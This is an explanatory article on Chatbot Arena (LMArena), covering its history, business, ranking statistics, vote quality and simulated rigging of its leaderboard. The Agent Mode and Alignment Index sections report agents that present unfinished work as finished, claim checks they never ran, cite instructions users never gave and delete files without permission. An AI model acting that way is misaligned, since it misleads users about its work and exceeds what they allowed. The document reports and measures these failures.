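# Chatbot Arena (LMArena): ranking language models by crowdsourced votes

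## What is Chatbot Arena, and why does its ranking matter?

Chatbot Arena is a free public website that ranks large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking people which answers they prefer. A visitor types a prompt on any subject, and two models answer it side by side with their names hidden. The visitor then votes for one of the two answers, calls the battle a tie, or marks both answers as bad. After the vote, the site shows the models' names. "Battle" is the site's word for each such comparison, and a statistical procedure turns the votes into a public ranking, the leaderboard. The site was later renamed LMArena, and since January 2026 it has been called Arena.

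A visitor who cannot choose after the first pair of answers can keep chatting with both models until one seems better, but most don't. *Chatbot Arena*, the platform's founding paper (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), reports an average of 1.3 turns per conversation. Hiding the models' names matters because voters might otherwise favor an answer for coming from a famous laboratory. Models sometimes reveal their identity, so the team uses a keyword filter to drop conversations that contain names such as GPT or Anthropic. The site also lets people chat with models they pick by name, but those votes do not count toward any ranking, as LMArena explained in a 2025 post about its methods. Nobody pays the voters, but they can use the models for free, and there were more than 50 to use by January 2024.

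### Why votes and not a test

In 2023 the usual way to compare language models was a fixed test with an answer key, such as MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions. Such tests are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them. But once the questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well because they have already seen the answers. Chiang and colleagues also objected that much of what people want from a chatbot has no answer key, a problem that keeping the questions secret would not fix. There is no single correct cover letter, for example, and for many complex tasks even experts could not give a definitive answer.

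Human judges were the obvious alternative, but one person might give an answer seven out of ten where another would give it five. Asking only which of two answers is better avoids this problem, and letting visitors supply their own prompts keeps new questions coming in. By LMArena's count in 2025, around 70% of each month's prompts were new. In the post that introduced the site, Arena said that a ranking built from such comparisons had to handle too many models to compare every pair often, place a new model after relatively few trials, and produce a single order. The team had earlier used OpenAI's GPT-4 as an automatic judge for its own chatbot, and found that this gave no good way to keep adding models.

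The method's drawback is that nobody checks whether the answers are correct. A vote records which answer a person preferred, so a wrong answer can win if the voter doesn't notice the error.

### From research project to company

LMSYS, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site on 24 April 2023, shortly after releasing Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA model. In the first week, the group collected 4,700 valid votes on a few open models, mostly on English prompts, and published a ranking that used the Elo system from chess. It later replaced Elo with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model better suited to estimating fixed strengths from a collection of results.

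By January 2024 the platform had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or roughly 8,000 votes per model, and was gaining one or two thousand votes a day. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, whose makers don't release the trained parameters, now competed with models that anyone could download. In March 2024 the team began testing models for providers (the companies and laboratories that submit them) before as well as after release.

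The project became a company in April 2025, founded by Wei-Lin Chiang, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Ion Stoica. All three co-wrote the 2024 paper, with Stoica as senior author. A month later they raised $100 million in seed funding at a valuation of $600 million, a very large sum for a website that had never charged anyone. LMArena wrote that it had been a "scrappy academic project" run by a few students who had not set out to build a company.

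Revenue came from AI Evaluations, a service the company introduced in September 2025. Model developers and other businesses pay for detailed analyses of how models perform with the Arena's users. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an investor research report, compares this to television ratings, in that the public supplies its preferences for free and the company sells them in aggregate to the industry, charging by the number of battles, votes and prompts a customer uses.

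In January 2026 LMArena announced that it had raised another $150 million in a round led by the venture firm Felicis and by UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money. The round valued the company at $1.7 billion, according to Roof and Drew in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. LMArena changed its name to Arena on 28 January. By the end of June its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, more than triple the December figure, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. The chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use rather than paying recurring fees, so the annualized figure is a projection from recent revenue, not a total of signed contracts.

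In October 2026 the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena's paying customers include laboratories whose models it ranks, which is one cause of the later disputes about fairness.

It is unclear how many people now vote. In its June 2026 announcement, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so most conversations don't affect the ranking. In an article the same month, Constantin put the number of side-by-side evaluations at "more than 10 million", which is hard to reconcile with 82 million votes unless the two figures count different things.

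### Who follows the ranking

Within a year of the launch, journalists were treating a change in first place as news. When Anthropic's Claude 3 passed GPT-4 in March 2024, Ars Technica ran a headline that began "The king is dead". In November of that year, VentureBeat reported that Google's Gemini had taken first place from OpenAI, and warned in the same headline that benchmarks "don't tell the whole story". Companies began to use the scores in their publicity. In April 2025, Meta publicized a score for Llama 4 that came from a different version of the model than the one it released to the public.

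The site also gives visitors an early look at unreleased models. A provider can enter a model under a code name, collect votes on it, and use the results to decide what to release. Visitors can try the model in battles, but LMArena's stated rule is that only publicly released models appear in the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared as "summit", and Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image appeared as "Nano Banana", a name people kept using after its release. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested prototypes there months before its R1 model caught the attention of Western media in early 2025.

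It is less certain how much investment depends on the ranking. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the Arena one of the most influential leaderboards in the field and wrote that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. This is an experienced observer's impression, and no one has traced particular investments to particular ranks. The revenue is somewhat firmer evidence of the Arena's influence, since laboratories would be unlikely to spend at this rate on data they ignored, though they are buying analysis and not a place on the list.

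Votes can also influence models more directly, as training data. LMArena shares some of its data with providers to help them improve their models. In October 2026 Arena reported training image generators on 5 million of its own votes, combined with scores based on written criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the Arena's live text-to-image ranking. Training on votes can produce models that people prefer, but this is a problem wherever the voters' taste is a poor guide.

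### What the company measures besides votes

Votes take time to accumulate and cannot establish whether an answer is true. In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. Later that month it added AutoEval, which gives models provisional scores until votes come in. Arena made a larger change for agents, which are models that plan a job and carry it out over many steps, searching the web, writing files and running programs. Building a website this way may take an hour and dozens of corrections, so few people would do it twice to compare two models.

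Arena's Agent Mode, open since June 2026, therefore gives each user one model, drawn at random, and never reveals which. People bring real work to it. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks, of which writing code was the largest category at 17.5%, ahead of research, planning and image work. The company then looks for signs of success or failure in the record of each session. As of November 2026 Arena used four:

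- Task completion: whether the user's last click on the approve or disapprove button for a task was an approval.
- Praise versus complaint: whether the user's messages during the task contain more explicit praise than explicit complaint.
- Steerability: whether the model's next response satisfies a user who has just corrected it.
- Bash reliability: how few retries the model needs to get back to a working command after its own mistake has made one fail. (Bash is a text interface for running programs.)

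The original version had a fifth, a penalty for trying to use tools that do not exist.

Because chance assigns the models, Arena can treat the whole thing as a randomized trial, with the model as the drug. For each signal the calculation is in essence

effect of a model = average outcome in its sessions − average outcome across all models, each weighted equally.

Suppose users approve 70% of the tasks one model handles, and the average across models is 60%. That model's effect on task completion is +10 percentage points. Arena averages the effects across its signals, weighting each signal equally and recent sessions more heavily, and calls the result "net improvement". Arena (2026) reported a net improvement of +12.19% for Claude Opus 5 in mid-August 2026, based on 1.79 million sessions and 49 models. A model's score can fall even if its behaviour doesn't change, because a strong new model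 raises the average.

By late November the company was publishing the results as index points, with separate rankings for different kinds of work. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first of 69 entries with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first on task completion alone, with Fable second, so Fable's large overall lead must come from the other signals. The median task also cost more with Fable ($33.11) than with Opus ($8.60).

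Random assignment removes one serious bias: people with hard jobs might all choose the same model. But the system may switch models mid-session when a response looks likely to fail, which makes the session hard to credit to either model. A bigger weakness is that three of the four signals depend on what the user notices. When Arena studied its session records, it found agents that left part of a job undone but presented the job as finished, which the company calls bluffing. A user who believes the agent will press "approve", and the bluff will be counted as a success.

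The Arena Alignment Index, which the company released on 8 October 2026 with its funding news, measures this kind of behaviour directly. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions on three failures. *Unauthorized action* means going beyond what the user requested or permitted; Arena found agents deleting files without permission. *False attribution* means ascribing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, as when an agent justifies a change by citing an instruction the user never gave. *Deceptive completion* means claiming that an unfinished task is complete. Arena also found agents claiming to have run checks they had not run.

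GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations of models did better than older ones. The index is narrower than its name suggests, because "alignment" usually refers to whether an AI system's aims fit human intentions or values in general, while these three failures concern honesty about the work and staying within instructions. An agent that carried out a harmful request as instructed and truthfully reported doing so would commit none of them.

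## How are votes turned into a ranking?

The ranking has to account for the strength of each model's opponents, not just its share of wins, because models on the Arena face different opponents. A model that wins 70% of its battles against the weakest entrants may be worse than one that wins half of its battles against the strongest. Opponents differ partly because the site pairs models of similar strength more often, since those comparisons are the hardest to settle. Models also come and go, so one that left in 2023 never faced most of today's competitors.

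### From Elo to Bradley-Terry

Until December 2023 the Arena used the Elo system from chess. Each player has a rating, and two ratings imply a probability that A beats B:

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After the game, A's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

A win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and K limits how much a rating can change after one game. Beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one, which accounts for unequal opponents. But the final ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. A is now the favorite, so losing the second game lowers its rating by about 17.5 points, to 998.5. If A loses first, it finishes at 1001.5.

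Giving recent games more weight is acceptable in chess, because players improve and decline. Most language models stay the same after release, so there is no reason for last week's votes to count for more than last month's. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a score updated vote by vote never converges, however many votes come in. The Arena's team had worked around the problem by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the results. This steadied the ratings but made the confidence intervals too wide, as Chiang and colleagues wrote in December 2023. With more than 130,000 votes collected, the team switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which hardly changed the order of the models but improved the estimates of uncertainty.

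Bradley-Terry uses the same curve as Elo, but gives each competitor one fixed strength, written ξ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

The models' strengths can't be observed directly, so they are estimated by maximum likelihood, which finds the strengths that would have made the actual votes most probable. The calculation uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. It is a logistic regression in which each battle is a data point, with +1 for one model, −1 for its opponent and 0 for every other model.

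Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores, and the scale needs an arbitrary anchor. The Arena multiplies the strengths by about 174 (or 400 if the formula uses powers of 10 instead of e) and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings. It then shifts every score by the same amount so that a reference model has a chosen value. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the reference as Mixtral 8x7B, an early open-weight model, fixed at 1,114.

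The Arena can rank two models, A and C, even if they have never met in a battle. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds of A beating B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, which corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70.4 points. The gap between B and C is the same, so A is about 141 points above C. Multiplying the odds gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which means that A should beat C about 69% of the time.

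By the same arithmetic, many gaps in score predict only a small advantage. A lead of 10 points means an expected win rate of 51.4%, 50 points means 57%, and 100 points means 64%. On 22 November 2026, according to Arena (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, for a predicted win rate of 51% between the two. The model in fifteenth place was 34 points behind the leader and should win about 45% of battles against it.

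### Weights, ties and software

LMArena excludes some votes from the ranking. Since July 2025 it has limited how many votes it counts on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which users try to identify the model they are talking to (under 4%).

The remaining votes do not all count equally. Without reweighting, a pair of models that met 1,000 times would have ten times the influence of a pair that met 100 times. In the founding paper, Chiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would show that pair. The result approximates a tournament in which every pair meets equally often. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that an improvement to the reweighting in July 2025 widened the confidence intervals. Wider intervals are to be expected because a few votes on a rarely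 shown pair now carry a lot of weight.

The Bradley-Terry model allows only wins and losses, so the Arena counts each tie as half a win and half a loss. Win rates calculated from the scores therefore include half of the ties. Counting ties this way also moves win rates toward 50% and narrows the gaps between scores. In November 2026, the top text model scored 1526 with ties counted and 1550 in Arena's version without them, which excluded nearly a quarter of the votes.

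Another, older way to handle ties is to assume that a judge declares one whenever the difference between two competitors falls below a threshold. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that methods using the same threshold for every pair missed the Arena's actual tie rates by more than 10%. Letting the threshold vary between pairs cut the error about a hundredfold and also improved the fit to wins and losses.

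Anyone can inspect how the live rankings are computed, because LMArena has made the software, Arena-Rank, open source. LMArena says it runs more than 30 times faster than the code it replaced. Outsiders can run it on the votes the company has released, including a set of about 140,000 from July 2025, but the released votes are a small part of the 9.2 million behind the text ranking.

### Confidence intervals and ranks

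Each score comes with a 95% confidence interval. If the Arena repeatedly collected fresh sets of votes from the same kinds of users and prompts, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the score being estimated. Until July 2025 the company calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. It drew a new dataset at random from the existing votes, with some votes repeated and others left out, then refitted the scores, and did this many times. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing.

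Halving the width of a score's confidence interval takes about four times as many votes. In a table Arena published in November 2026, the top text model had 1526 ± 10 points from 4,273 votes, and the second had 1522 ± 5 from 20,779.

The original rule for ranks built in this uncertainty:

rank = 1 + number of models whose whole interval lies above yours

Several models could share first place under this rule. Arena has since replaced it with two figures, a "raw rank" and a "rank spread". The raw rank orders models by score, without ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst positions compatible with the intervals. The best position is calculated by the old rule, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of the model's own. In the November table, the leader's interval ran from 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval lay wholly above it,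 but two extended above 1516, so the leader's rank spread was 1 to 3.

Further down, the raw rank can be almost meaningless. The model in 24th place had a score of 1485 ± 10 from 3,995 votes and a rank spread of 9 to 50. With small samples, even first place can be uncertain. In one table in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), based on only 52,096 votes, the first-place model had 179 votes and a rank spread of 1 to 38.

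Even the rank spread is a little too narrow. A rank depends on every model's score at once, and about 21 of 427 separate 95% intervals would be expected to miss the true score. The founding paper used wider intervals, designed to contain all the true scores together. The leaderboard's published intervals appear to be calculated separately for each model, since ± 10 is about what a single model with 4,273 votes would get that way.

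### Choosing which pairs to show

Votes are scarce, so it matters which battles the site spends them on. The sampling rule in the founding paper shows each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair's win rate:

chance of showing a pair ∝ √(variance / n) − √(variance / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has. If two pairs have equal variance, one with 10 votes is over 900 times as likely to appear as one with 1,000.

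Chiang and colleagues tested the rule on simulated votes, generated from scores they had fitted to 213,576 real votes. Estimating win rates to a given precision took 4,400 votes with the rule, compared with 6,800 with random pairing. For the scores, which decide the ranking, the reduction was much smaller, from 17,200 votes to 16,400. How often the Arena has shown each company's models in practice is disputed.

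### What the calculation assumes

Bradley-Terry assumes that a single number describes each model. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C by a larger margin than either of those. Real preferences can be circular, however. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 of 100 battles. The best fit gives all three models the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing, when the actual rate is 60%.

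Each model's strength score also has to stay fixed, and votes have to be comparable over time, but companies can change a model without changing its name, and the mix of users and prompts can drift. Finally, a chain of opponents has to connect all the models. If two groups of models have no such link, the votes contain no information about the gap between them. Old models can provide these links, and battles against models no longer listed still count in the fit.

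All of these problems came up when the team switched to Bradley-Terry and began to score two versions of GPT-4 separately. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Users may have preferred the March version, but it had left the site by the time the June version arrived, so the voters might have changed, and it had never been compared with the models added later. The team put the March version back on the site to collect new votes, and it was still doing well after the first 1,000.

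A larger change came in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which it had been turning into battles partway through. The prompts in these chats were longer and harder than the old ones, and more of them involved coding. The votes also favored the model on the left, and models from the same company as the one the user had already been talking to. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias to estimate its size and remove it from the scores. These terms correct for the biases Arena noticed but not for the difference in prompts, so a model that is better at coding than at conversation may gain from the change without having improved.

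### How a third model can reorder two others

If every pair of models meets equally often, ranking by Bradley-Terry score gives the same order as ranking by average win rate against all the other models, because the best fit always makes each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. This makes the method behave like the Borda count, an election rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) established this link and showed that it holds even when voters want different things for reasons the data do not record.

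The Borda count has a well-known weakness. Suppose each pair of models meets 100 times:

| Battle | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 55, B wins 45 |
| A against C | A wins 60, C wins 40 |
| B against C | B wins 80, C wins 20 |

A beats both B and C. But B has 125 wins to A's 115 because it does better against C, and the fit puts B about 25 points ahead. Without C, A leads by 35 points. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting methods in machine learning, lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other head-to-head.

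Whether A or B should rank first depends on what the ranking is for. For choosing between the two, the most relevant result is which one wins more of the votes between them. A reader who wants the model that does best against a typical alternative may prefer B, but that result depends on which other models are on the list.

Removing one model from real Arena data can change how the others rank. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) removed the most influential model from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Of the other 63, 28 changed places, one of them by ten. But this also removed 6.2% of the votes, and losing that much data would cause some reshuffling anyway. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using over 100,000 votes on 55 models. Including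 or leaving out a whole family of models, such as all the Claudes, could move others by one to four places. Deleting the same number of battles at random explained some of the movement but not all. For 38% of models, including or leaving out one other model had a larger effect than the random deletions could produce.

### How few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they could delete to change the top-ranked model if they chose which ones. Trying every combination is impossible, so they estimated how much each vote affects the score gap between two closely ranked models, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place, and deleting three changed which models were in the top five.

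Both of the deleted votes were upsets, in which one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such votes have the most leverage because, as in Elo, a result pulls on a score in proportion to how surprising it is. The team ran the same test on other data, including basketball results and MT-Bench, a set of 80 prepared questions with expert judges:

| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place | Share |
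|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Arena, images as input | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Two votes among thousands can move a score only slightly, so the two GPT-4 versions must have been almost level to begin with, and their order was unimportant. It is more worrying that ranks based on confidence intervals were fragile too. In some of the datasets, a model that was alone in first place under the interval rule lost that position after a small number of deletions.

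Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the test to reversing votes and adding new ones. With the same number of Arena votes, reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine changed the leader. Huang and colleagues had found that two deletions were enough, so all of these figures are upper limits on the number of changes needed. In a stricter test, the lower of two neighboring models had to end up with its whole interval above the other's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets, and sometimes they could not do it within their limit of 5% of the data. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on the Arena, though, 19 deletions or 12 reversals were enough, according to their approximate formula for the intervals. Random changes barely affected the overall order.

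A model's lead can be statistically significant and still depend on a small share of the votes. A confidence interval doesn't reveal this because it describes how much a score would vary with a different random sample of votes, and a random sample almost never omits exactly the few votes that matter most. If A beats B in 5,100 of 10,000 battles, the 95% interval for A's win rate runs from just over 50% to 52%, so A's lead is statistically significant. Yet deleting 200 of A's wins, 2% of the votes, would leave the two models tied.

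Collecting more votes does not remove the problem. With a million battles, 501,000 wins would be just as significant, and deleting 2,000 of those wins (0.2% of the votes) would erase the lead. Larger samples let the Arena detect smaller differences between models, and deleting a smaller share of the votes is enough to erase them.

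## What do the votes measure, and can they be rigged?

A vote does not show how carefully the voter read the answers. To check the votes for their 2024 paper, the founders, Chiang and colleagues, had Berkeley graduate students rejudge 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students did not know which model wrote which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the student and the pairing. They agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time and differed mostly on prompts that had no single right answer.

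The founders attribute the difference mainly to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors, which helped the weaker models. Voters gave GPT-4 Turbo 81% of its battles against Llama 2, while the two students gave it 89% and 87%. Those win rates equal a lead of about 250 Arena points from the voters and 330 to 370 from the students. The students also gave GPT-4 Turbo a larger lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo than the voters did.

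The agreement rates are high partly because GPT-4 Turbo was so much better than its opponents that everyone usually picked it. Two judges who picked it at random, but as often as the voters and students did, would agree 67% to 75% of the time, ignoring ties. One student's agreement with the voters on the Llama 2 battles was no higher than that. A harder test would use two models of nearly equal strength, like those now at the top of the ranking.

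### Who votes, and what they ask

The founders expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast up to August 2024 and found that the most active 1% of voters, identified by network address, cast 22% of them.

The prompts show more about the voters' interests. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, slightly more than half of prompts were in English, compared with 77% up to January 2024. About 26% involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. In November 2025, Arena classed only 5.5% of prompts as expert-level.

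In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted about 136,000 battles from the same months by topic and found that the overall ranking was a poor guide to some topics. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. For home maintenance, though, the order was almost the same as overall. About 30% of prompts concerned software and AI, so the overall ranking gives a lot of weight to programmers' preferences, which differ from one programmer to another.

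Some votes contain almost no information. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings such as "hi there". Most models reply to these in much the same way, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of these battles.

A redesign in May 2025 let users continue a conversation after voting. Two new models then respond, and both receive the previous winning answer as context. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in them and Gemini models did worse, though the drop was smaller when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model. The score therefore depends partly on how well a model continues a conversation that another model started.

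### Separating style from content

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. Style control, which the team introduced in August 2024, tries to estimate how much this matters and remove it from the scores. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the method starts by measuring four things in each answer: its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature it then calculates a relative difference between the two answers:

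difference = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens count for little in a long answer and a lot in a short one. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 2% on this measure, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 33%. After rescaling the differences so that the four features are comparable, the method adds them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

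P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A − s))

Here s is the sum of the four differences, each multiplied by its own coefficient. The regression estimates the coefficients and the models' strengths together. If longer answers tend to win no matter which model writes them, the regression attributes that advantage to the length coefficient instead of the models' strengths.

Length mattered far more than formatting:

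| Feature | Coefficient, all four features | Coefficient, formatting only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | not included |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win about 56% of battles between equally strong models. Formatting seems to matter more when the analysis leaves out length, presumably because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long.

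Adjusting for style moved some models a long way. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. Style control is now the default for the text ranking, according to the benchmark tracker LLM Reference. Arena made an exception for its search ranking in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently.

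In 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, using a language model to label the tone of each answer. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very positive answers beat them 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Controlling for tone and emoji as well as formatting moved Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick (the version behind Meta's disputed score) down and Claude 3.7 up.

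Style control can't separate voters' preference for length from their preference for what the extra words contain. A worked solution to a reasoning problem is longer than a bare answer and may also be more accurate, in which case the regression attributes some of the model's real quality to length. The opposite error is also possible, because the effect of anything the method doesn't measure, such as flattery, stays in the model's score. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials. The adjusted score estimates how two models would compare if their answers had the same length and layout, which is slightly artificial because someone choosing a chatbot will get its usual style along with its content.

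### Correct answers or pleasing ones

Votes on mathematical questions directly test whether voters reward correctness. Jung and colleagues found 2,773 battles over mathematical questions with a definite answer. They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the responses, and kept the 2,143 battles on which the two models agreed. In 23% of these, one response was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Voters often chose wrongly on complex formulas and on precise calculations such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

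In another 67% of the battles, both responses were correct, and voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. They chose one correct answer over another about 800 times, while correctness could have decided about 490 battles. So voters favor correct answers, but on questions like these they usually have to choose for other reasons. This will happen more often as models improve.

Conciseness was a feature of 50% of the winning answers and elaboration of 48%, so those other grounds aren't simply a taste for length. Preference and accuracy can also go together. MiniMax-M1 was only 19th overall, but voters ranked it first in mathematics and it came fourth in accuracy.

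Surge AI, which sells evaluation data and so has a commercial interest in the question, examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer included the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge argues that voters skim for a couple of seconds and reward length, bold text and emoji, and that no statistical correction can make such data reliable.

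The cake pan is a clear case of a wrong answer winning. But Surge's own judges could be mistaken, and on many prompts a disagreement is only a difference in taste, so 52% is not an error rate. Even the graduate students, comparing models of very unequal strength, disagreed with each other in 10% to 21% of battles. The 52% also depends heavily on how Surge chose its 500 votes. In Jung and colleagues' larger sample, voters did far better than chance when one answer was right and the other wrong, though only in mathematics.

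The Arena does not appear to have replied to Surge directly. Replying to other critics, LMArena wrote that it was "a positive thing" when models optimize for the preferences of millions of people, and pointed to its work on style and tone. That is a reasonable defense of measuring preference, but it doesn't address the objection about unnoticed errors. Arena's July 2026 ranking, which takes factual accuracy into account, does more to address it.

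### Rising standards

Voters have also become harder to please. Chen and colleagues looked at battles between models that had not changed, because they were either dated, fixed versions or had downloadable weights. Any shift in verdicts on the same two models must therefore come from the voters, their prompts or the way the platform runs the models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base averaging 17.1%. The share rose in each of 14 pairs with enough votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

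The researchers then tested the other explanations. The rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with no follow-up, and it persisted when they allowed for changes to the website. It also appeared within individual voters, at 1.90 points a month among those who voted over at least a month. Newcomers' first recorded votes were harsher too, which suggests that they brought higher standards with them. The log has no prompt text, so a subtle change in what people asked could still have contributed. It also doesn't show whether voters expected more or read more closely.

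From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Among votes that picked a winner, however, the share going to the stronger model showed no trend, with a margin of error of about two points either way over the whole period. In 2023 that share fell at first, when there were few votes and few models. The evidence that relative judgments are stable is therefore good for 2024 but weak for the months before it.

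A "both are bad" vote is an absolute judgment that neither answer was good enough. Voters' standards evidently rose as AI improved. The average model on the site in August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023, but voters rejected both answers about as often as before, in 20.6% of battles compared with 19.4%. A company that tracked only such ratings could conclude that an unchanged model had deteriorated. Chen and colleagues propose keeping some fixed models in the battles and subtracting the drift seen on them. In their test on 18 models, this reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

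The ranking is better protected because it depends on relative verdicts, but it is not completely protected. Ties narrow the gaps between scores, and so do "both are bad" votes if they count as ties. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 66.5% of decisive votes. If decisive votes fall from 80% to 70% of the total and the rest count as ties, its lead shrinks from about 94 points to 82, even though its share of decisive votes hasn't changed.

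### Rigging by outsiders

All of this assumes that people vote honestly. Fleisig and colleagues simulated what would happen if some did not, using the public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. They added up to 10,000 manipulated votes or prompts, or up to 10 copies of an existing model, and recalculated the ranking:

| Simulated manipulation | Largest rise |
|---|---|
| Strategic votes | 20 places |
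| Prompts chosen to suit one model | 15 places |
| Copies of other models | 15 places |
| Copies and chosen prompts together | 45 places |

A fairly large number of models could rise two or three places with under 2,000 strategic votes, less than 2% of the votes. 23 of the 55 models could rise more than ten places with up to 10,000 strategic votes. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move up, and those just below a cluster of closely matched rivals were easier. Votes in battles that don't include the favored model can also help it by lowering its rivals' scores, a weakness the method shares with the Borda count.

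The number of votes needed to rig a ranking grows roughly in proportion to its total votes. 2% of the text ranking's 9.2 million votes would be 184,000, but several specialized rankings are about as small as the simulated one. New models' scores may also be easier to manipulate because they rest on fewer votes. For a model with about 4,300 votes, like the leader in November 2026, turning 43 losses into wins would raise its win rate by one percentage point and its score by roughly seven points, which was the gap between first and second place on 22 November.

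These figures show what manipulated votes could do if they were counted. Fleisig and colleagues did not test how many would get past the site's defenses, because they chose not to attack the live site for ethical reasons. Their main results also assume that the manipulator can tell which models wrote the anonymous answers. In their tests, they correctly identified open-weight models more than 80% of the time, but proprietary models only about 40% to 50% of the time.

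### How well the defenses work

The founders' paper describes an early detector for suspicious voters, which compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. Evidence against a voter accumulates as their votes repeatedly depart from the usual pattern. The detector checks this evidence at five random points in the voter's first 100 votes, which makes the checks harder to evade.

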